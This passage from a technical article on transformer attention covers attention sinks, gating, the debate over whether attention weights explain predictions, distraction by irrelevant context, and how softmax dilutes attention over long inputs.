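Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks also actively suppress information. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's value vector has a cosine similarity of about −0.2 with other tokens' value vectors, which have a similarity of about 0.2 with one another. Many small attention weights on those other tokens therefore add up to a drift in a shared direction, which the first token's value partly cancels. When the researchers scaled that value down to zero in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily. If the sink were purely passive, perplexity should have barely changed.

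The experiment shows that the short vector matters, but it is weaker evidence that cancellation is the reason. The vector is the same in every text, so later layers may have adapted to it during training. The reported cosines also limit how much it can cancel. Suppose a head spreads the rest of its weight evenly over many tokens with those cosines. If the first token's value is 0.05 times as long as theirs, cancellation can make the output at most about 15 per cent shorter than the first token's value. If it is 0.3 times as long, the limit is about 37 per cent. In the first case, nearly all the reduction in the head's output comes from the value being short.

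Barbero and colleagues see sinks as protection against over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes token vectors alike. When they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they also removed the opening marker. They also trained small models on the same amount of text with different context lengths. Almost no sinks formed at 128 tokens, and many more formed at longer lengths, where there are more tokens to mix.

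The training experiment is better evidence than the Gemma result, because removing the marker can disable a model. In one of their small models that was always trained with the marker, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56 nats. The change may have spread through Gemma because the model was malfunctioning. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) also found that suppressing sinks need not make a model worse at predicting text, so whatever protection they offer must be available by other means.

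These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A head that puts its weight on a short value also mixes less information between tokens, whether or not the value cancels anything. Some sinks do carry a substantial signal, however. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds in vision transformers, where a sink may be the class token or a patch. One kind had very short values, and setting them to zero changed little. The other had values of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every patch. Setting those values to zero changed the final patch vectors considerably, but replacing them with a sink value from another image had much less effect, so most of the shared signal was not specific to the image.

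*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a similar contrast in models that read both text and images. In most of the models with sinks, a few image tokens took 29 to 77 per cent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the output vector's length. In the Gemma-4 layers that can't reach the sink at the start of the text, the image sinks had values of ordinary size and did affect the output, although an attention map looks the same in both cases.

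### Other ways to attend to nothing

If heads attend to the first token in order to output almost nothing, they should stop when given another way to do that. The simplest way is to add 1 to the denominator of softmax, which is equivalent to adding a token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that this cut the first token's share of attention from 65 to 3.3 per cent.

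In OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, each attention head has its own learned score for attending to nothing. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Richard Wang, 2026) reports that this option receives 48 per cent of the attention weight in layers that attend only to nearby tokens and 34 per cent in layers that attend to the full context. Half of the full-context layers still give the first token 9 to 17 per cent, but its value vector is no longer short, so they seem to use it as content.

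Wang also trained matched models with and without the option to attend to nothing. At 350 million parameters, the ordinary model put 11 per cent of its weight on the first token, while the other put 53 per cent on nothing. The ordinary model put much of its surplus weight elsewhere, with 46 per cent of its total going to the quarter of tokens with the shortest values, compared with 13 per cent in the other model. The first token's share can therefore greatly understate how often heads have nothing to add.

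The option improved prediction by 0.005 to 0.019 nats, depending on model size, which raises the probability of the correct token by at most 2 per cent. At 350 million parameters, most of the average gain came from one of three training runs. Ordinary models evidently learn their own way to switch attention off, which works almost as well.

Another solution is to add a gate, which multiplies the entries of each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's vector. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of this gate in a model with 15 billion parameters.

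| Gate | Weight on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| From the current token, separate for each head | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| From the current token, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| From each context token, applied to its value | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| The same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| From the current token, never below one half | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappears only when the gate depends on both the head and the current token and can close almost completely. An off switch for a single head would need these properties. The lower perplexity also has other causes, since the gate shared across heads achieved most of the improvement while leaving much of the sink in place. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the non-linearity that the gate adds.

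At 32,000 tokens, which is within the length they were trained on, the gated model and the ordinary one scored about the same on the RULER benchmark (79.8 and 79.5). When the researchers extended the context to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that nobody has shown the same benefit at the context lengths the newest systems handle.

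A gate replaces only the sinks that switch off attention's output. When Fesser and colleagues added a gate to a vision transformer, sinks with small value vectors vanished, but the number of sinks that broadcast a shared vector rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image.

### Selective about when to act

Averaging a head's attention weights across positions hides the few positions where it behaves differently. Suppose a head gives the first token 99 per cent of its weight at 95 positions out of 100, and gives a matching token 95 per cent at the other five. The first token's average weight is 94 per cent, so the head's attention appears not to depend on the text. But with the value lengths used earlier, the vector the head adds at each of those five positions is at least 15 times as long as the one it adds at any other. The formula for a weighted average describes the head's output at all 100 positions,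 but it doesn't show that the head has a large effect at only five.

Whether such a head selects by relevance depends on what switches it on. The apostrophe head responds to a punctuation mark. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but attends to the first token in Wikipedia text, so it responds to the kind of text rather than a particular need for information. Filter heads come closer to selecting by relevance, because they respond to a condition set by the question. When Sen Sharma and colleagues confined those heads' attention to the start token, they in effect used the sink to switch the heads off.

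## Experiments that change the attention weights and watch the output

Llama 3.3 70B usually failed to pick the right list item when its filter heads could attend only to the start token, so the weights in those heads matter. Many people assume the same of attention in general when they colour the words of a text by attention weight and treat the result as a record of what the model relied on. If they are right, changing the weights should change the model's answer. Researchers first tested this systematically in 2019, on networks far smaller and simpler than current language models.

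### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and pass information along. Their main model read each text in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer averaged these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into an answer. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, finding diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about a text.

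"Attention is not Explanation" changed only the attention weights in trained models and kept the word vectors fixed. One experiment shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and measured the median change in the prediction. The change was often close to zero, even for texts in which one word had most of the weight.

In another experiment, they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but leave the prediction almost the same (within 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering). They often found weights that hardly overlapped with the originals. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was". The predicted probability that the review was positive was 0.01 with either set of weights.

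The main exception was diabetes. When the model had predicted that a patient was diabetic, changing the weights changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words in a discharge summary are near-certain signs of the disease.

The weights also correlated weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input. In the recurrent model, the correlation between weights and gradients was about 0.44 for film reviews, where 1 means they rank the words identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. When the task was to tell baseball posts from hockey posts, it was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. In a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging, it rose to about 0.67 for the reviews and 0.75 to 0.79 for the posts.

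This difference may explain why the recurrent models' predictions changed so little. In effect, the final layer scores each word vector for or against an answer, and the prediction depends on the weighted average of these scores. New weights can't push that average outside the range of the scores. If the network has already spread the evidence from "waste" to the neighbouring words, all the scores are similar, so changing the weights barely changes the prediction.

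Suppose the scores of "what", "a" and "waste" are 0, 0 and −6 when each vector represents only its own word, and −4.5, −4.5 and −5 after the network has spread the evidence across the three vectors. The table gives the probability of a positive review when one word has a weight of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each.

| | Most weight on "waste" | Most weight on "what" |
|---|---|---|
| Each vector represents only its own word | 0.8% | 35% |
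| The network has spread the evidence | 0.7% | 1.0% |

### Removing the highest weights

Working independently, Serrano and Smith (2019, *Is Attention Interpretable?*) removed items instead of swapping weights. They set a model's highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings.

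In recurrent models whose last attention layer averages over sentences, removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the predicted class in 9 to 14 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset. Removing a random sentence changed it in 2 to 5 per cent. The top sentence therefore matters more than most, but removing it usually doesn't change the prediction.

This is weak evidence that the model had not used the sentence, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which may be enough to classify it. After this debate, many researchers turned to switching off whole heads, but *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the same difficulty with that method, since another head may do the same job.

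Serrano and Smith also removed items in ranked order until the model's predicted class changed. A good ranking of importance should change the class with few removals. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention weight for more than half of the texts.

The amount of mixing made a large difference. Recurrent models that averaged over words often kept their decision until most of the words were gone. Models in which each vector drew only on the two words to either side changed their decision much sooner, and models without any mixing changed it sooner still. The attention weights were most informative in the models without mixing, where each vector represented a single word. In those models, the weights ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better.

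### The reply, and what each side meant by "explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the swapped weights on two grounds. The first is that a trained model computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters it learned together with all the others, so it is no longer the same model if the weights are freely swapped. Jain and Wallace bypassed this computation and chose new weights separately for every text, so they did not show that any trained model would attend in that way. Jain and Wallace had already acknowledged this limitation.

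The second objection is that an explanation need not be the only one possible. The film reviews average 179 tokens, and a two-class classifier reduces each one to a single number. Many different weightings will therefore give the same result, but the model still used one of them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests on the classification tasks. They first trained models with equal weights on all words. This barely lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, on the two topic-sorting tasks (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934). A model doesn't need attention for these tasks, so researchers can't use them to test whether attention explains its predictions. For diabetes, the score fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

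Second, they trained the same model from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between runs, so it is less remarkable that Jain and Wallace could find different weights.

Third, they trained models to imitate the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. These models had about the same accuracy and considerably different attention weights, though the differences were less extreme than when Jain and Wallace chose weights separately for each text.

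Finally, they gave various sets of weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation and uses the weights to classify the text. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
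| From an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped even a network that had no access to context, so they tend to fall on informative words. The adversarial weights did much worse on three of the four tasks, but this is weaker evidence against Jain and Wallace than it seems, because an adversarial model can learn during training to move evidence to other positions and attend to it there. Its weights would then be of little use to a network that sees isolated words, but they would still correctly describe where the adversarial model gets its evidence.

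The two papers also mean different things by "explanation", so they disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. For Jain and Wallace, weights explain a prediction if the highly weighted words are responsible for it, so different weights should produce a different prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a faithful explanation, which describes what actually produced the output, from a plausible one, which gives people a sensible reason for it but may be inaccurate. They accept that alternative weights count against faithfulness if a whole trained model produces them, and they found such models. Alternative weights don't count against plausibility, which people have to judge.

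Alternative weights exist in transformers too. Suppose a head's values are the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Equal weights give an average of 2, and so does putting all the weight on the second token or half on each of the other two. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output whenever a text has sufficiently more tokens than the head's value vectors have entries. In BERT, whose value vectors have 64 entries, more than 65 tokens are enough. When one token has nearly all the weight, however, the alternatives may differ only slightly from the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection also applies, because the head computes only one of these sets for a given text.

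### A weight on a position is not a weight on a word

Transformers have no recurrent layers, but their attention layers also mix information between positions, so a later head that attends to "bank" may be collecting information about a river.

As a rough illustration, suppose each layer replaces a tenth of a vector's content with content from elsewhere. After 12 layers, about 28 per cent of the vector still comes from the original word, if we ignore any of the word's content that returns from other positions. A head that gives this position a weight of 0.6 therefore gives the word itself only about 0.17.

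Induction heads depend on token vectors that contain information about other tokens. A map of these heads' attention weights shows a link between tokens A and B, but the head is matching A with the information about A in B's vector.

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LLMs Explain't* when they tried to use attention to study abstraction. They wanted to know, for example, whether the attention weights between "Labradoodle" and "dog" show that a model represents a Labradoodle as a kind of dog. They found that the cosine similarity between each token's vector and its original embedding had dropped substantially by the middle layers.

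Abdelhalim and colleagues also shuffled the token vectors, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions. The attention maps still looked as if they showed linguistic relations. If this result holds, a sensible-looking map is poor evidence that a model represents the relation. But they give no figures for these results and no full list of models, and they don't explain how they judged whether a map looked linguistic.

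A lower cosine also doesn't prove that a vector has lost information about its word, because a layer can move that information into other directions. Brunner and colleagues trained a mapping from BERT's internal vectors back to the input tokens, and it usually identified the right token, though less reliably in later layers. The original word typically remained the largest single contributor to the vector at its position, but its share shrank with depth. Reading attention weights as links between words is therefore an approximation, and it gets worse in deeper layers.

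### Boosting attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention in the text generators GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model carry context forward. To test whether attention to these tokens matters, they added a fixed number, at most 2, to their attention scores in every head and layer.

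The largest boost raised the mean attention weight on these tokens at a distance of five positions by 16 to 24 per cent of its small starting value. In OPT-1.3B, for example, the weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131.

| Model | Runs | Effect of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | Worse by up to 5.03 percentage points |
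| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Better by 1.6 points on average at 10 to 30 tokens, worse by 0.3 at 40 to 90 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's processing but does not drive it. Their experiment supports this only weakly. They report the effects as changes in "degradation", which they define as the decline of attention with distance but also use for predictions. They define no separate measure of behaviour for this experiment, so it is unclear how far the table describes behaviour. Their only check that the boost had worked was at a distance of five tokens, although many of the null results concern much longer distances.

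The shift is also puzzlingly small. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight by about 7.4 relative to a token without the boost, but the rise was only 24 per cent. The check may have covered all tokens, not just function words, because the starting value for OPT-1.3B is the same as the paper's average for all tokens at that distance. If so, the 24 per cent figure understates how much weight the function words gained.

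In a separate experiment, the models had to recall one of four invented names. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84 per cent of trials and Llama 3.2 1B in 58.5 per cent. Attention also declines faster with distance in the Llama model, so its worse recall is what one would expect if attention mattered, although Dangal and Shakya count the result against the importance of attention. Better evidence for their view is that recall improved with distance in both models while average attention fell, though the names were also further apart in those trials.

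Inserting commas at clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random words at random positions. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, commas lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007 and random words by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya infer that function words help through what their vectors contain, not through the attention they receive. But a token's vector can affect other positions in a transformer only if some head attends to it, so the two explanations are not alternatives. At most, the results suggest that function words already receive enough attention.

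Averaging over all heads can also hide the few that matter. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases in which a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases in which it used the word anyway. It reports that the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.2 per cent of the attention when the model obeyed and 1.1 per cent when it did not. "Do not" received 0.6 per cent in both cases.

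### Changing the heads that carry the answer

More targeted changes can have large effects. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found a few heads in Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 that copy whichever multiple-choice option they attend to. Changing these heads' attention can directly change the model's answer.

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes an experiment on looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. The researchers ran a model twice on the same input, with and without an intervention that steers what each loop computes, and then swapped only the attention weights between the runs. Giving the steered run the unsteered run's attention weights lowered its accuracy from 99.7 to 68.1 per cent.

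In Ouro, a looped language model, transferring only the attention weights from the steered run produced 248 correct answers out of 256, compared with 251 under full steering. Transferring only the values, or weights from an unrelated problem, produced no correct answers. These swaps partly meet Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection, because the model itself computed the weights on the same input, although it was being steered in one of the runs.

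Which tokens gain attention also matters. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes InstABoost, a method that adds a fixed number to attention scores in every head, as Dangal and Shakya did. It boosts the tokens of an instruction, which are relevant to the output by design, so that the instruction has more influence on what the model writes. Boosting tokens without regard to relevance, such as every comma, would be unlikely to bring the same benefit.

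### Why changing the weights cannot settle whether attention selects

To treat a head's attention weights as evidence of what a model used, a researcher has to test that head on the kind of input in question. The test should also check what the vector at the attended position contains and whether the same information is available elsewhere. It should measure the length of the value vectors too, because a token with a high weight may contribute almost nothing if its value vector is short, as is often the case for the first token.

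Replacing the attention weights tests only whether the weights influence the output. Selection also requires relevance to influence the weights, so even a successful test of this kind doesn't settle whether attention selects relevant context.

If changing the weights doesn't change the output, the model may still have attended to a relevant word, because other positions may have held the same evidence. If the output does change, something other than relevance may have set the original weights. For example, the heads that Sun, Kong and colleagues studied copy a wrong option as readily as a right one. To test whether relevance influences the weights, an experimenter has to change which token is useful and let the model compute its own weights, as when filter heads process a new question about the same list.

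## Irrelevant context that changes the answer

Adding irrelevant text to a prompt tests whether a model can ignore it, while the model still computes its own attention weights. If the model selected relevant context perfectly, its answer would stay the same. In many experiments the answer changes, which seems to be evidence that attention just blends whatever the prompt contains.

### One word before a question

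Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the unfinished sentence "Greece is located on the continent of", and "Europe" was by far the most likely next word. When they added a sentence about Iraq being in Asia before it, "Asia" became the most likely. Adding just the word "Asia" also made "Asia" more likely, although "Europe" was still more likely than "Asia".

In contextual entrainment, a token that has already appeared in the prompt becomes more likely to come next, whatever the question. An induction head copies a token only when the token before it recurs, but entrainment occurs without that repetition. The experiments compared four kinds of context, illustrated here with a question about what colour mangoes are inside.

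| Kind of context | Text before the question | Word that becomes likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

All four kinds had this effect in GPT-2 XL and in four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The word usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the context could multiply it by 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. However, a word that rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 will usually still be less likely than the right answer.

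Related statements also made the right answer more likely. Llama 3.1 8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". When a sentence saying that Russia's primary language is Russian came first, the top continuation was "Spanish". The sentence about Russia doesn't contain the answer, but it makes clear that the next word should be a language, and a model that ignored every sentence without the answer would miss this clue.

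### The heads behind the effect

Niu and colleagues searched for the heads responsible in Llama 3.1 8B by giving each of its 1,024 heads an on-off switch. They trained the switches to widen the gap between the right word and the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible. This turned off 30 to 110 heads, depending on the type of fact.

For capital cities it turned off 36. The table gives averages for these questions. A word's score here is its logit, which a final softmax turns into a probability.

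| Model | Distracting context | Score of right word | Score of distracting word | Rank of distracting word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 19.51 | 8.75 | 1,757 |
| Original | Yes | 20.68 | 12.99 | 38 |
| 36 heads off | No | 19.49 | 7.87 | 1,707 |
| 36 heads off | Yes | 21.21 | 8.01 | 1,290 |

With the heads off, the context still raised the right word's score but barely raised the distracting word's, so most of the copying was gone. The model lost at most about 3 percentage points on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation. The right word had an average rank of 1.00 in all four rows, so entrainment, though strong, almost never changed the answer on these questions.

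The search optimizes only for a wider gap between two words. It doesn't show where the 36 heads attend or whether they would be useful in a prompt where the repeated word is the right answer.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that matter across many types of fact. In six models, turning off a shared set of 2 to 4 per cent of the heads roughly halved the tendency to repeat a whole sentence from the prompt. Turning off the same number of random heads left the tendency unchanged. Turning off the shared set also raised average accuracy with distracting context from 60.7 to 64.5 per cent, but lowered accuracy without it by 2.3 points. Their measure probably includes some ordinary induction, because once a model has repeated the first words of a sentence, induction heads can supply the rest.

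### Instruction tuning and model size

Liu and Chu also measured how often distraction leads to wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of questions that three models answered correctly before and after instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests.

| Model | No context | True statement about something else | False statement about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
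| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |

The middle column is the better test of selection. "Tokyo is part of France" is false, but it is directly relevant to the question of which country Tokyo is in, so a model that follows it has used context about the right subject. A true statement about Paris is irrelevant to that question, and the tuned models mostly ignored it.

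Training may explain the difference. An untuned model has learned to continue documents, and words that have occurred in a document tend to occur again. A word that is irrelevant to the question can therefore still help predict the next token. If so, some entrainment helps with the training task and becomes a fault only when people use the model to answer questions.

Larger models can be better at resisting some distractions and worse at resisting others. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied two older model families in *Better and Worse with Scale*. In one family, a false statement about the subject raised the score of the incorrect word it contained by 9.69 in the smallest model, with 111 million parameters, and by 2.30 in the largest, with 13 billion. The effect of a random word grew from 0.82 to 1.97. They suggest that larger models copy more readily but are also better at rejecting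 statements that conflict with stored knowledge. Liu and Chu found that the effect of false statements grew slightly with size in newer models, though they measured whole sentences instead of single words.

### Naming a wrong answer in order to deny it

GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". If the prompt first says that the tower is *not* in Chicago, GPT-2 answers "Chicago". Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, call this context hijacking.

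Researchers tested GPT-2, LLaMA 2 7B and two versions of Gemma on 21,919 factual prompts, each with a right and a wrong answer. They added "Do not think of" and the wrong answer to each prompt up to five times. After one mention, the models gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one on a much larger share of prompts, and that share grew with each repetition. Mentioning the right answer in the same way had the opposite effect.

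Hijacking comes close to testing whether models follow a fixed rule about repetition or respond to relevance, because it keeps the repeated words but cancels their relevance with "not". GPT-2 followed the repeated words despite the "not". The instruction-tuned Gemma took some account of "not", but Jiang and colleagues could still mislead it. Copying doesn't fully explain these errors, though, since mentioning "France" also made models more likely to give the wrong answer "French".

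### A memory that counts clues

Jiang and colleagues propose that a language model works like an associative memory, in which the tokens of a prompt serve as clues and the model outputs whatever they jointly point to. They studied this with an artificial task in which each token has a list of yes-or-no properties. A prompt consists mostly of tokens that share many properties with the answer, but it does not include the answer.

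They proved that a one-layer transformer can solve a noise-free version of this task almost perfectly if the prompt is long enough. In their construction, the query and key matrices are zero, so every token gets the same attention weight. The value matrix then makes each token raise the scores of all the tokens that differ from it in exactly one property.

With three properties, for example, the token 001 votes for 000, 011 and 101. The table counts the votes for two prompts.

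| Prompt | Votes for 000 | Votes for 111 | Most votes for any other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001, 010, 100 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 001, 010, 100, 011, 101, 110, 110 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The four added tokens are clues to 111, and they outweigh the three clues to 000. Word order has no effect in this model, so a "not" could not cancel a clue. This resembles hijacking, in which each extra mention of the wrong answer makes the model more likely to give that answer.

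The memory retrieves by the similarity between the clues and the answer, which the value matrix stores. The claim that attention works by similarity, however, is about the attention weights, which are all equal in this construction.

In another version of the task, only tokens that share their first property with the answer are informative. Trained models gave these tokens more weight, which Jiang and colleagues describe as selecting relevant information. But the last token, which supplies the query, always shares that property too. A head that preferred tokens similar to the last one would also give the informative tokens more weight, so the result is consistent with attention selecting by relevance or by similarity.

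To imitate hijacking, they replaced more and more of the clues to one answer with clues to another, and the trained model gradually switched answers. Switching is correct in this task because only the clues determine the answer, but it is a mistake in the Eiffel Tower prompt, where the sentence rules out Chicago. The simulation therefore explains how clues can accumulate, but not why a model fails to apply the negation.

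### How length dilutes a weight

Distraction can also come from the sheer number of other tokens. Suppose one token's score exceeds the scores of N competitors by g, and the competitors all score the same. Its attention weight is

weight = e^g / (e^g + N)

The table gives this weight for a lead of 5, and also the lead the token would need for a weight of 0.60. The last column shows the result of applying a correction, Scalable-Softmax, to the same lead of 5.

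| Competitors | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for 0.60 | Weight with Scalable-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 | 0.995 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 | 0.99997 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 14.2 | above 0.999999 |

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that this dilution is unavoidable in a standard transformer with a fixed vocabulary if its heads attend to the whole context. The gap between a head's highest and lowest scores has a limit that doesn't depend on the text's length, so the largest possible weight on any one token falls towards zero as the number of tokens grows.

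The theorem doesn't determine how soon this matters, because the limit differs from head to head. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the gap between the highest and lowest scores in Gemma 2B averaged 5.69 over all heads. A head with that gap can give a single token at most about 7 per cent of its weight. The largest gap was 14.78, and a head with that gap could give one token up to 99.8 per cent of its weight, or up to 72 per cent in a context of a million tokens.

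Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. The network was right 98.6 per cent of the time with 16 items, 53.8 per cent with 1,024 and 12.4 per cent with 16,384.

A token's information can still be useful when its weight is small. If all value vectors have length 1, the token with a weight of 0.015 contributes a vector of length 0.015. If the 10,000 competitors' values point in random directions, they largely cancel, and their weighted sum has a length of only about 0.010. But if their cosines with one another are about 0.2, as in Llama 3.1 8B, the sum has a length of about 0.44, far more than the relevant token's contribution.

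### Ways to keep attention concentrated

Veličković and colleagues sharpened softmax whenever a head's weights were too spread out. This raised accuracy only from 53.8 to 57.7 per cent with 1,024 items and from 12.4 to 14.0 per cent with 16,384. One reason for the small gains is that a wrong item sometimes has the highest score in large sets, and sharpening can then give it even more weight. *SSA* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which softmax puts nearly all the weight on one high-scoring token even if it is irrelevant to the task.

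*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) proposes Scalable-Softmax, which multiplies every score by s · log n, where n is the number of tokens and each head learns its own s. The last column of the table uses s = 0.43. Nakanishi found the formula by letting a model learn a separate multiplier for each context length, and the learned values followed a logarithmic curve.

He then trained models with 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens. Those with Scalable-Softmax could still find a key piece of information reasonably well in texts about ten times as long. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) found that the correction helped with almost every method it tested for encoding token positions. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) instead adjusts scores according to a token's distance, and reports success at 16 times the training length or more.

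These methods protect a lead that a token already has, but they don't ensure that the right token has it.

### Long contexts in 2026

Many of the models in these experiments are old or small, and leading models now accept a million tokens. But *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) points out that a model that accepts a long input may not use it well. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 generation and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks.

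Finding a single fact in a long text is now a nearly solved problem. CodingFleet, a company that compiled published test results, lists scores of 96 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 99 per cent for Gemini 3 at a million tokens. At that length, an attention head would give the fact only 0.015 per cent of its weight if the fact's attention score were 5 higher than that of every other token. These models must therefore produce larger gaps in attention score, correct for length, narrow down the candidate tokens or combine many weak signals.

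A harder test, MRCR, repeats similar requests in a long conversation and asks for one specific instance, as LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* explains. Because the requests are alike, a model can't find the right one by its similarity to the question alone. The table gives scores from CodingFleet and *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) for the version with eight such requests.

| Model | Length in tokens | Score |
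|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | up to 1 million | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |

Scores more than doubled from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and fell by more than half from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. These swings between neighbouring versions suggest that training and design choices matter a great deal, and that weighted averaging alone doesn't determine the result. Newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, may do better. Astra came out in September 2026 with a context window of a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*.

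The entrainment and hijacking results are harder to generalize to the newest models. The largest model in those studies has 72 billion parameters, and Liu and Chu tested Qwen3 with its reasoning mode turned off. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can use it to restate the question and discard a distracting sentence.

### Which part failed

A distractible model may still select relevant context, though imperfectly. People are distractible too, yet few would conclude that human attention doesn't select. Someone told not to think of an elephant will probably think of one, as Jiang and colleagues note, and people take longer to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. The comparison has limits, because a person who reads that the Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago doesn't then think it is there.

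We also can't tell from a wrong answer which part of the model failed. Some head must have given weight to the irrelevant text. But other heads may have found the right token, as filter heads do, and the error may have come from what that token's vector contained.

*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) reports errors of this kind in Gemma 2 9B. For instance, the model had to decide whether a bank seen by someone holding a fishing rod was a geographical feature or a financial institution. Adding up to five random sentences from Wikipedia lowered accuracy sharply. The prompts were at most about 200 tokens long, so dilution over thousands of tokens can't be the cause.

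They suggest that the answer depends on the order in which two processes happen across the layers. The vector for "bank" has to take in information from "fishing rod", and the vectors for the question's tokens have to take in information from "bank". If the second process happens too early, the question's vectors take in the wrong meaning. Adding random sentences made the vector for "bank" express the right meaning at a later layer.

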